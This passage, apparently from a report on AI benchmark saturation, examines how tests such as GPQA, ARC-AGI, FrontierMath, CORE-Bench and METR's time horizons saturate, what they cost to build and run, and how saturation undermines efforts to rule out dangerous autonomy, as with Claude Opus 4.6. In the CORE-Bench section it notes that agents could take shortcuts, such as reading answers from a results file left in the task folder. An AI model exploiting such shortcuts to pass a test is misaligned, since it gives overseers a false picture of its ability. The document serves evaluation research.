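| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
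| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice. The 60 benchmarks stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

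The index also leaves out half of Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation, because it measures whether the top models' scores are close together but not whether they are close to the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79%, and they themselves call this stagnation. On GPQA Diamond, the top five scores they recorded ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%. The index is 0.80 if calculated with the 564 items they list, or 0.88 with the 198 in the set. Both values are high, yet the best score later rose to 95.5%.

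### What the 60 benchmarks show

By the published index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. If each group had about 20 benchmarks, the standard error of this 12-point gap would be about 16 points.

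Age and size had the most consistent effects when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together. Their model accounted for 88% of the variation in the index, but it used nine kinds of property and only 60 benchmarks, so it could fit these closely without being able to predict saturation in a new test.

The age result also doesn't show how long a test lasts, because the study covers each benchmark at only one point in time. A saturated five-year-old test may have reached saturation last month or in its first year. The selection rules left out tests that developers had stopped reporting, so the old tests in the sample may be unusually durable.

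Part of the effect of size comes from the formula itself, since a larger *m* lowers the index even when no score changes. If the test in the example had 6,400 items instead of 400, its index would fall from 0.84 to 0.49.

The evidence on secrecy is the weakest. Akhtar and colleagues state in their conference abstract that hiding test data has no protective effect, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate for private tests could be anywhere from 7% to 93%, so even a very large benefit from secrecy could go undetected.

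Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-written tests were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This fits the idea that harder tests last longer, but they treat the finding with caution because the crowdsourced tests were older overall. ARC-AGI was one of their two examples of a test that had resisted saturation, but models have since nearly solved its first two versions.

They found little or no independent effect for the other properties:

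| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | 28 closed, such as multiple choice; 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Language | 44 English-only; 16 multilingual | English-only tests were more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Templates | 14 with questions built from templates; 46 without | No significant difference |
| Documented faults | 40 with; 20 without | Faulty tests were more saturated, but 21 months older on average |
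| Popularity | Citations and use in developers' reports | No significant link to citations after adjusting for age, or to use in reports |

This list omits refreshing because Akhtar and colleagues never tested its effect. They recommend it anyway, and name Dynabench and a broad collection of tasks called BIG-Bench as examples of designs that resist saturation, but neither is among the 60 tests they measured. They excluded BIG-Bench because its public scores were out of date. They did measure two refreshed pools, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, and found both saturated. Regular updates may still be good practice, for the reasons given in the section on refreshed pools, but this study contains no evidence that they make a test last longer.

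### An earlier survey

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks, using results from Papers With Code, a public database. Only 51% of them had results from three or more dates, so many were used too little to become saturated.

For 654 of the more active benchmarks, Ott and colleagues traced how the best result changed over time. Some benchmarks used several measures, which gave 1,079 curves. Software sorted the curves into three groups by shape:

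- 460 rose fairly steadily
- 378 rose early and then flattened
- 241 stayed flat for a time and then jumped

The last group shows that a test may not be finished just because scores have stopped rising. Before the jump, those 241 curves would have been grouped with the flat ones. The sorting also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the highest recorded result as the top of the scale.

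The survey probably missed many of the shortest-lived tests, since a test's curve had to include at least five record scores spread over at least a year. Ott and colleagues also estimated from a sample of papers that the database held only about a third of all record-setting results. That estimate rests on only 14 papers, so the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

They suggested that benchmarks with many different parts, or ones their owners keep updating, might last longer, but doubted that constant updating would be practical enough to catch on. LiveCodeBench has had no new problems since April 2025, which suggests their doubt was justified.

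### The designs side by side

The table follows individual tests from release to their most recent known state. "Half marks" is when the best score is first known to have reached 50%. A dash means the figure is missing or doesn't apply. MMLU and SWE-bench Verified are fixed public tests that use none of the six designs, and are included for comparison.

| Design | Example | Release | First score | Half marks | End and reason |
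|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | MMLU | 2020 | 43.9% | By 2023 | About 2024: solved |
| None | SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | – | – | February 2026: leaked and faulty |
| Adversarial collection | ANLI | 2019 | 48–74%, depending on round | At release, except round 3 | Still separates models, at up to 77.9% in November 2026, but is now a fixed test |
| Refreshed pool | LiveCodeBench | 2024 | – | – | April 2025: unmaintained; January 2026: replaced in a major index |
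| Refreshed pool | LiveBench | 2024 | 64.7% | At release | Still in use in May 2026; top scores bunched near 79% |
| Private test set | ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% | 2024 | July 2026: solved, at 97.5% |
| Private test set | ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | – | By July 2026 | July 2026: nearly solved, at 90.4% |
| Private test set | ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | By September 2026 | Running, at 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness |
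| Expert exam | GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | By September 2024 | Late 2025: solved |
| Expert exam | Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 13.4% | Between May and September 2026 | Running, at 61.4%; October 2026: replaced in a major index |
| Expert exam, also private | FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | By June 2026 | June 2026: first version replaced as faulty; September 2026: second version solved |
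| Time horizon | METR's version 1.1 | January 2026 | 320 minutes | – | November 2026: replaced |
| Other open scale | MirrorCode | June 2026 | 56% | At release | Running |
| Other open scale | FrontierMath Erdős | 2026 | 3% | – | Running; people and AI had solved 17 of 68 problems by late October |

A score of 50% represents more progress on some tests than on others. Models had reached 50% on GPQA Diamond by September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 60% according to Epoch AI. But each question on that test has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and 50% is only a third of the way from there to a perfect score. On FrontierMath, where guessing scores almost nothing, 50% is about halfway.

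METR's suite began running out of hard enough tasks sooner than its row suggests. By early 2026, the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the suite's tasks, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026).

### Why the lifetimes are hard to compare

Averaging the lifetimes for each design wouldn't reliably show which design lasts longest. Private test sets would look best because ARC-AGI-1 took about seven years to be solved, but several other factors explain that at least as well as its private test set does.

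#### Starting difficulty

Two tests with the same design can last for different lengths of time because their starting scores differ. If the log-odds of success rise by 2 a year on both, a test that starts at 5% reaches 95% in 2.9 years, while one that starts at 40% takes 1.7 years.

Not all of the extra time is useful, though, because a test that every model fails is no better at separating them than a saturated one. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the leading models scored between about 0.2% and 0.5%, so their scores were little help in telling which was best.

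#### Era

MMLU lasted about four years from a starting score of 43.9%. FrontierMath Tier 4 had much harder questions and a starting score of 5%, but it lasted only 14 months because AI improved faster in 2025 and 2026 than it had in 2021.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracks 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. The best scores rose on every major benchmark after 2020, and rose together even when the benchmarks tested different skills. Much of the rise in a test's scores therefore comes from general progress, which the test's builder can't control.

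The first two versions of ARC-AGI are a useful check because they have the same owner, the same kind of puzzle and similar secrecy. Version 2 was harder, yet a model had nearly solved it after 16 months. On version 1, the best score took four years to rise from about 20% to 53.5%, then less than two to reach 97.5%. The early scores came from competition entries with limited computing power, which accounts for some of the difference in pace but probably not most of it.

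It is fairer to compare tests from the same year. Three in the table came out in 2025:

| Test | Main questions | Age at the score shown | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mostly private | 14 months | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Private test sets | 16 months | 90.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Public | 20 months | 61.4% |

Humanity's Last Exam has lasted the longest of the three tests, even though its questions are public. This is evidence against secrecy being the deciding factor, although three tests are too few to settle it. The exam may have lasted partly because it covers far more subjects than the other two. Errors in its answer key also lower scores, but with about 15% of the key in doubt, they explain less than half of the gap between its scores and 100%.

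#### Tests that are still running

An average based only on finished tests leaves out the evidence from tests that are still running. For example, if two tests ended after 12 and 16 months and two others are still running at 14 and 20 months, the average would be 14 months, even though one of the running tests has already lasted 20.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, counts each test for as long as anyone has observed it:

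1. At 12 months one test of four ends, so 75% survive.
2. The test that is only 14 months old then drops out of the count, because nobody knows what will happen to it later.
3. At 16 months one of the two remaining tests ends, which leaves half of 75%, or 37.5%.

The estimated median life is 16 months, when survival falls below 50%. The method assumes that the tests still running are otherwise like the rest, which is doubtful here because the newest tests are also the hardest and are taken by the strongest models.

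#### Different kinds of ending

A test can fall out of use because models solve it, because people find faults in it or because they lose interest. LiveCodeBench lasted about a year, counting to its last new problems, or nearly two years, counting to when Artificial Analysis dropped it. Artificial Analysis also replaced Humanity's Last Exam while scores still had plenty of room to rise.

Many tests also combine designs. FrontierMath is both an expert exam and a largely private test set, so its 14 months can't be attributed to either design alone. With so few examples per design, release date and task difficulty explain the differences in the table better than design does.

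### What a saturated test can still measure

All of these lifetimes assume that a test is finished once accuracy stops separating the best systems. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that owners retire tests too early. Its example is CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. At the hardest level, the agent's only instructions are in the project's introductory file.

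Strong agents were first useful for exposing faults in the tasks that weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal. Nadgir and colleagues searched the logs of high-scoring runs and found 15 errors in the 45 hardest tasks, such as wrong answers and impossible instructions. In 20 tasks, an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a results file left in the folder.

The corrected test, version 1.1, has 39 tasks and was saturated from the start. One agent solved all 39, and five other set-ups solved 38 each. Nadgir and colleagues also tried 12 set-ups on 19 tasks, mostly from fields that CORE-Bench had not covered, such as physics and engineering. Scores ranged from 84% to 100%, a difference of three tasks, so high scores don't seem to depend on the original fields. However, both sets use the same kind of task.

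#### Cost, reliability and software

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both solved 38 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run.

Nadgir and colleagues then ran five agents five more times each and asked them how confident they were in their answers. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%. They were less confident when commands had failed during the run, though those failures had no bearing on whether the final answer was right. Their confidence predicted wrong answers no better than chance, so a user couldn't rely on it to decide which results to check.

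The harness also made a large difference, and the best one depended on the model. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, and 51% with CORE-Agent, a harness based on open-source software. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 100% with CORE-Agent and 92% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

A model could also get the same score with two harnesses but fail different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 7 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 7 with another harness, OpenCode, but only one task was in both groups. Nadgir and colleagues infer that the harness changes which tasks a model can solve. Two unrelated sets of seven failures would share one or two tasks by chance, about the overlap seen here, which suggests that no fixed group of tasks was too hard for the model. But the model might also fail different tasks when rerun with the same harness, and these comparisons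 mostly use one run each.

In the logs, agents that found the cause of a fault in the original code and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that gave up on the code and rewrote it. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, which suggests that it isn't just because agents may turn to rewriting on harder tasks.

#### Human speed-up

Nadgir and colleagues also measured whether an agent helps people do this work. Five of them, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person tried five papers alone and five with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4, in random order and with a limit of three hours per paper.

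Working alone took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The true difference may be larger, because 5 of the 25 solo sessions hit the time limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did everything after the person started it.

However, the participants had also written the study, and they knew when they had help. Nobody checked the answers against a verified reproduction, so the result covers speed but not accuracy. It also came from a separate experiment on the same kind of work, using new papers and 50 new sessions with people, rather than from the saturated test.

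*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench takes its tasks from Code Ocean, a website for sharing research code that runs, so the benchmark favours projects people can already reproduce. The 20 papers in the speed-up experiment weren't guaranteed to be reproducible, and Nadgir and colleagues deliberately included two that earlier researchers had failed to reproduce perfectly. A perfect score on CORE-Bench therefore doesn't show how well an agent would handle research code that doesn't work.

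## What the designs cost to build and maintain

Test builders pay for item writing, expert review, human baselines, grading, model runs, corrections, security and staff time. Few publish a full account of these costs, and most published figures cover only one or two of them.

### Writing the items

Adversarial collection was cheap while crowd workers could still fool the models. Based on ANLI's average times, writing its 3,200 test items took about 250 hours. At an assumed $15 an hour, that comes to about $3,700, or a little over $1 per item, not counting pay for the people who checked the items.

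Hiring specialists costs far more. GPQA cost roughly $100,000, according to a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity in 2026, who recalls that the price shocked many academics. The total works out to about $220 for each of the 448 questions.

HLE's organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000, according to Phan and colleagues. This averages $200 over the 2,500 questions, but about 1,950 of them won nothing. Their writers got the chance to be co-authors of the paper instead. Paying $500 for each of those questions would have added nearly $1 million.

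The price OpenAI paid for FrontierMath does not appear to be public. Epoch's job advertisements offered mathematicians $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, and some contractors also got $2,000 a month. An outside estimate based on these advertisements put the total at $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. For the 300 problems OpenAI commissioned, the same method gives about $190,000 to $1.1 million.

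For Tier 4, the payment rose to $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. If all 50 problems earned that reward, the writers received $375,000 in total. To finish the set, Epoch brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend in May 2025. They found 10 problems that the model could not solve, which works out to about six days of a mathematician's time per problem. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia tried a problem that he considered suitable for a PhD, and the model solved it in about ten minutes.

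Open problems cost nothing to invent, but someone has to make their solutions checkable. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, a mathematician writes a separate checking program for each problem, and Epoch AI says its main cost is paying mathematicians. It sells access to these programs to help fund more problems, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. FrontierMath Erdős was easier to assemble because a Google project had already translated 50 of its 68 problems into Lean.

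The ARC Prize Foundation built a game studio to make ARC-AGI-3, as its president, Gregory Kamradt, discussed in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation Built a Game Studio*. The foundation hired eleven game developers, changed how it paid them halfway through and dismissed some who didn't work out. It also abandoned Unity, a commercial game engine, and wrote its own. It tried 414 games on people and included 135 of them in the test. Kamradt said that recruitment, management and checking took much more work than he had expected, but he gave no total cost.

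The foundation's expenses for 2024, before most of this work, were $290,559, according to Siviq, a website that compiles the tax filings of US nonprofits. The $2 million the foundation offers in 2026 is prize money for people whose systems do well on its tests, so it isn't part of the cost of building the tests.

### Review, corrections and secrecy

HLE's first round of review covered about 13,000 questions, with one to three reviews each. If a review took ten minutes and reviewers earned $50 an hour, that round would have cost between $110,000 and $325,000, most of it spent on questions that never reached the final exam.

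Finding and correcting errors after release adds to a test's cost. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, for a total of at least 828 reviews. If each review took an hour and engineers were paid $100 an hour, the audit would have cost about $83,000 and covered just over a quarter of the test. The cost of FrontierMath's corrections, which covered 42% of its problems, is not public.

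Keeping problems secret mostly takes time. Tier 4's writers signed a confidentiality agreement and could discuss problems only on the messaging app Signal, since ordinary email might end up in a model's training data. Private test sets also need secure servers and staff to run each submission, but there seems to be no public figure for these costs alone.

### Running and grading

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public comparison of AI agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine tests, at a total cost of about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 for running one agent on eight of HAL's tests.

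Tests cost more to run when tasks are longer and models reason for longer. One pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). A pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a related set of programming tasks, cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three leading models. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* describes an older comparison in which Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 running OpenAI's o1 on seven mostly question-and-answer tests. The model produced 44 million tokens, eight times as many as GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

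On FrontierMath Erdős, the limit of $300 per problem caps the bill for one model at $20,400. Epoch AI spent about that much on GPT-6 Astra's official run. It then made further attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total to more than $220,000 for five solutions. The successful attempts cost $47 to $1,384 each and at most $5,400 together, so over 97% of the money was spent on attempts that failed. Every failed attempt in the official runs used up its budget, so a test like this is most expensive to run while models are still bad at it.

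*EarlyEval* proposes to save money by predicting how an agent's attempt will end and stopping it early. In trials on three agent tests, this reduced the number of steps while largely preserving scores and rankings. The researchers also checked the predictor on agents left out of its training data. Its predictions might still be wrong for a new model that recovers from mistakes unusually late, which is the kind of model a frontier test needs to measure correctly.

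Grading by software costs almost nothing per item. Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that human grading used to be unaffordable for tests with a thousand items, but that it may make sense when one output costs tens of thousands of dollars to produce. If an output costs $20,000, hiring an expert to grade it for two days at $1,000 a day adds 10%. People also grade the outputs for the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, but Burnham said its builders disclose little about what the graders are paid.

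### Human baselines

A human baseline can be fairly cheap if people work on short problems together. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant to Epoch that the funder Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2025. The grant was to pay for a tournament in which mathematicians would attempt some of FrontierMath's problems, and for tests of whether the benchmark captures everything models can do.

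Timing people on long tasks is expensive. The METR researcher who gave GPQA's price also estimated the work needed to add 50 tasks of 32 hours each to the time-horizon suite. Timing two people on each task would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours for METR's whole first suite. The researcher expects this to cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

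A million dollars for 3,200 hours is about $310 an hour, which presumably includes recruitment and other overheads. At $100 an hour, the total would be $320,000. Both totals hold only if every attempt succeeds. In METR's first suite, only about half the attempts at the longer tasks did. At that rate, 100 successful baselines would need nearly 200 attempts, and the cost would nearly double if people who failed worked as long as those who succeeded.

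The same numbers give a rough price for keeping the test useful. Suppose the new tasks extend its range by one doubling, from 16 hours to 32, and the best horizons double about every four months. The million dollars then buys four months. If pay and the number of tasks stay the same, the next doubling needs tasks twice as long and costs twice as much:

| Task length | Hours of human work | Cost | Time bought | Cost per month |
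|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 3,200 | $1 million | 4 months | $250,000 |
| 64 hours | 6,400 | $2 million | 4 months | $500,000 |
| 128 hours | 12,800 | $4 million | 4 months | $1 million |
| 256 hours | 25,600 | $8 million | 4 months | $2 million |

On these assumptions, a batch of tasks costs eight times as much as one built a year earlier, and the first year's three batches cost $7 million in total. This calculation is not a forecast. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, each batch would extend the test's useful life by slightly less. Using fewer tasks would cut the cost but widen the confidence intervals.

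Instead of timing people, METR could also estimate how long they would need, as it did for most of the long tasks in version 1.1. This would avoid most of the cost in the table, but the horizons of the best models would then depend largely on guesses about human speed.

### Cost per month of useful life

Dividing known costs by a test's useful life makes it easier to compare the one-time cost of an exam with the monthly costs of a test that needs ongoing funding.

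| Test | Known cost | Period | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | About $100,000 to build | 24 months, until solved | $4,200 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | $500,000 in prizes | 20 months to September 2026, still running | $25,000 so far |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Up to $375,000 in payments to writers | 14 months, until solved | $27,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | About $20,000 per model tested | Recurring | $20,000 with one new model a month |

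GPQA was by far the best value, and the true gap is probably wider, because the HLE and Tier 4 figures leave out staff, review and corrections. But GPQA came out when graduate-level questions were still hard for models, and a similar $100,000 exam would not last two years now.

The Erdős figure shows that a test can be expensive to run even when its items cost almost nothing. Testing one model a month would cost nearly as much per month as HLE's prizes, spread over HLE's life so far. HLE has running costs too, but collecting one model's answers to its 2,500 short questions is cheap by comparison.

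Refreshed pools have recurring costs, and there seems to be no public figure for what LiveBench, LiveCodeBench or SWE-rebench spends. Running the models may not cost much. If LiveBench ran 45 models on 200 new questions a month, and each answer took 10,000 tokens at o1's average cost in the Artificial Analysis comparison (about $63 per million), the monthly bill would be about $5,700. Most models were cheaper than o1. The time people spend writing and checking new questions probably costs more.

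The closest figure for the cost of private test sets is the ARC Prize Foundation's total spending in 2024, which averaged about $24,000 a month if its tax filing covers a full year. That total probably includes work on the competition and new tests as well as the hidden sets. It may understate the real cost, because the filing shows no pay for the foundation's top officer. The foundation had a team of two that year, and its co-founders provided all the money.

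The owner of an exam pays for it before knowing how long it will last. If models had solved Tier 4 after 7 months instead of 14, its cost per month would have doubled to about $54,000. The owner of a refreshed pool can stop paying as soon as the scores bunch together. But a pool also stops being useful when money or volunteers run out, whereas a finished exam needs little further work from its writers.

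### Can spending keep up?

Burnham and Adamczewski accept that good tests are becoming more expensive, but they expect the results to become more valuable too, because what AI can do and which system is best matter more as AI grows more powerful. Adamczewski adds that a team with the only unsaturated test would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggests measuring spending on benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue.

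The sums so far are tiny compared with AI development budgets, which Burnham notes run to tens of billions of dollars a year at some companies. The $7 million for a year of longer METR baselines would be 0.07% of a $10 billion budget. If the cost rose eightfold each year and the budget stayed the same, the share would be about 0.6% in the second year and 4.5% in the third. An AI company could afford this for some time, but even $1 million is more than three times what ARC Prize spent in 2024.

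The comparison therefore helps only if AI companies pay, and outsiders then have to trust tests funded by the companies being tested. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath showed how this can go wrong. AI companies have also donated to ARC Prize, which said in *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* that it would spend the money on ARC-AGI-3's games and software. In an earlier appeal for donations, ARC Prize offered some donors a place in advisory groups that help set the criteria for future tests. Governments or independent funders could pay instead, but their grants would have to be much larger than those described here.

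The METR researcher considers rising cost the fundamental problem with new tests, but adds that they also take a long time to build. Models may saturate a test before its builders finish it, and paying more doesn't make one person complete a long task sooner. The researcher expects that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no test from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

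The time needed to measure human baselines becomes a hard limit as tasks get longer. At 40 hours a week, one person needs about six weeks to finish a 256-hour task and about six months to finish a 1,024-hour task. That six months is longer than the four months that the last doubling in task length would add to the test's useful life. On the same assumptions, METR would need 1,024-hour tasks only 20 months after it needed 32-hour ones. It could start timing people earlier, but then it would have to choose the tasks before knowing what models can do.

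Burnham thinks builders can reduce the delay by building smaller tests more quickly. They could release a few of the hardest tasks first and drop the project if models solve them. Adamczewski points out that people can write many tasks at the same time, and that MirrorCode would have gone much faster with three full-time engineers. Both suggestions work well for tests made of separate problems, but they help less when builders need to measure how long a person takes to finish months of work.

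AI also speeds up building the tests. When pressed for a number, Adamczewski guessed that it makes him about twice as fast, but warned that people are bad at estimating this. Even if he is right, the whole project speeds up by less. If a test needs three months of programming followed by three months of human trials, doubling the programming speed shortens the project from six months to four and a half.

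#### Items written by AI

In 2026 AI was already helping people turn their ideas into working test items. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch had AI translate 18 of the problem statements into Lean. The translations passed an initial review, but Epoch warned that errors might remain and was looking for more experts to check them. For a chess-puzzle test, Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code, while Burnham reviewed the puzzles and told it what was wrong with them.

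AI was worse at coming up with ideas. Burnham wasn't impressed by the unsolved mathematics problems that models proposed for Epoch's collection. Adamczewski found their suggestions for MirrorCode programs weak on the whole, but the models could give him a long list to choose from, and suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 already met more of his criteria. METR's researchers thought much the same of whole evaluations designed by AI.

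People also still have to check cheap AI drafts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis needed 14 volunteers to vet their AI-written inference items, which were far simpler than anything in an expert exam. If a mathematician has to spend a day on each proposed problem, checking a thousand AI-written problems would take a thousand days of work. Burnham's rough guess is that within six months to three years, probably towards the later end, AI will be able to build a whole benchmark from a one-line request.

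## Applied or foundational work: where durable test design belongs

If AI can soon build a whole benchmark from a one-line request, new test items will become cheap, and funders will have to decide what else is worth paying for. Many funders divide evaluation work into two kinds. Applied work builds and runs tests to inform a particular decision, such as whether to release a model. Foundational work develops the methods that many tests rely on, such as scales, ways of linking scores and estimates of error.

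Funders separate applied tests from foundational methods because the tests are useful immediately but only for a while, whereas the methods take longer to develop and are supposed to last. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals on capability evaluations listed three separate areas: new benchmarks for AI agents, research on the science of evaluation, and outside evaluators' access to models.

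The same funder's FrontierMath grant to Epoch AI paid for some applied and some foundational work. Mathematicians' results on the problems would have lost much of their value when Epoch corrected the exam 15 months later, but lessons from checking whether the exam captures everything models can do could apply to other exams.

### Does rapid expiry favour methods?

The argument for funding methods is that they help with every later test. Suppose a batch of tasks costs $1 million and stays useful for four months. A new method costs $500,000 to develop and cuts the cost of each later batch by 20%. The method pays for itself after three batches, or one year. If batches lasted only two months, it would pay for itself in six months. The method is therefore a better investment when batches expire faster, provided it still works on later batches.

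Some methods last for decades. Glenn Brier published his forecasting score in 1950, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Evaluators now use both on AI systems.

Procedures for collecting data can become unreliable much sooner than the mathematics. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and AI slowed them down. By February 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the same kind of trial as unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, so the raw data probably understated how much AI helped. Many also ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task a poor measure of output. The trial was meant to develop a general method, but it lasted only about as long as a benchmark. Time horizons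 could also become unreliable if skilled people become unwilling to work without AI while METR times them.

Methods also depend on a supply of good items. A funder who paid only for better linking would get more precise comparisons of older models but learn little about the newest ones.

An independent funder may have good reason to pay for a test that expires in a year. AI companies need tests for their own release decisions and could supply the new items, but relying on them would bring back the trust problem that FrontierMath had.

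### Where one project does both

Time horizons are the best example of applied work that produced a new scale. METR developed them to find out how close AI systems were to dangerous levels of autonomy. Before time horizons, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, each saturated benchmark was replaced by a harder one whose scores weren't comparable with the old ones. Measuring tasks by the time they take humans let METR draw one trend line across several years of models.

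Other designs raise general problems as soon as they are used. The owner of a refreshed pool must link batches of questions to compare March scores with June scores. The owner of a private test set has to know how much each published score reveals about the questions.

Still, most new items add nothing to the methods. LiveCodeBench grew by 655 problems between its first and sixth releases, and its builders collected them all in much the same way. A scale can remain in use through several sets of items and still measure the wrong thing. If METR's tasks differ too much from real work, as Naam's comparison with OpenAI's research tasks suggests, narrower confidence intervals won't fix that.

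Writing new test items can show how well a method works. METR had to write more tasks, as it did for version 1.1, to find out how much its trend depended on the choice of tasks.

Each design therefore has parts that expire and parts that another test can reuse:

| Design | What expires | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collection | Items that fooled a particular model | The routine of writing, testing and checking items; the failure rate as a measure |
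| Refreshed pool | Each batch of items; reference models that companies withdraw | Collection software; filtering by date; ways to link batches |
| Private test set | Items, and their secrecy after many submissions | Access rules; statistical limits on what repeated scores reveal |
| Expert exam | Questions; experts' scores on questions that later change | Review procedures; estimates of how many questions are faulty |
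| Task time horizon | Tasks that the best models can do; software for running agents | Human time as a scale; the fitted curve; estimates of timing error |
| Other open scales | Unsolved problems, once someone solves them; votes on outdated models | Rating formulas; item response theory; software that checks proofs |

Human baselines fall between the two columns. If people took two hours to complete a task, that measurement stays true of that task and those people, and METR can reuse it whenever it tests a weaker model. But it can't help METR find the upper limit of what a model can do if the model always succeeds at two-hour tasks.

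What carries over may also take more work to use as models improve, because the same amount of writing and review yields fewer sound items.

### Showing that a model is below a danger threshold

Saturation does the most harm when a developer wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A test can support that claim only if the model fails it after the developer has made a serious effort to get its best performance. The tests therefore stop being useful just as models get close enough to the danger threshold for the results to matter.

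Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company's safety policy reserved stricter safeguards, called ASL-4, for models that crossed certain thresholds. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 lists the tests for automated research, including difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified and tasks such as forecasting a time series, training a language model, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move and writing a compiler. The next model, Opus 4.6, saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that they "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy" (quoted in lifearchitect, 2026, *The Memo*).

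On one task, Opus 4.6 made a program run 427 times faster with an experimental harness. Anthropic associated a 300-fold improvement with about 40 hours of expert work, according to the LessWrong post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*. This suggests that the model could do at least a week's work of that kind. It doesn't show whether the model could choose its own experiments, notice a bad result and keep a project going for months, as a researcher has to.

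#### The survey of 16 staff

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The staff judged that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had already used such a survey for Opus 4.5, but it mattered much more once the tests had saturated.

The employees also estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. The highest answer means doing eight times as much work and the lowest 1.3 times as much, a sixfold difference. They may have had different jobs, or different ideas of what counts as productivity.

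Sixteen people also can't represent a whole company very precisely. Even if they were a random sample and all answered no, up to 17% of the staff might have answered yes (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A larger survey would lower that limit, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most employees shared. Outsiders may also distrust a developer's survey of its own staff.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions, and noted that its own research had found people poorly calibrated on similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. More fundamentally, METR objected to the threshold itself, because AI could greatly speed up research before it fully automated anyone's job.

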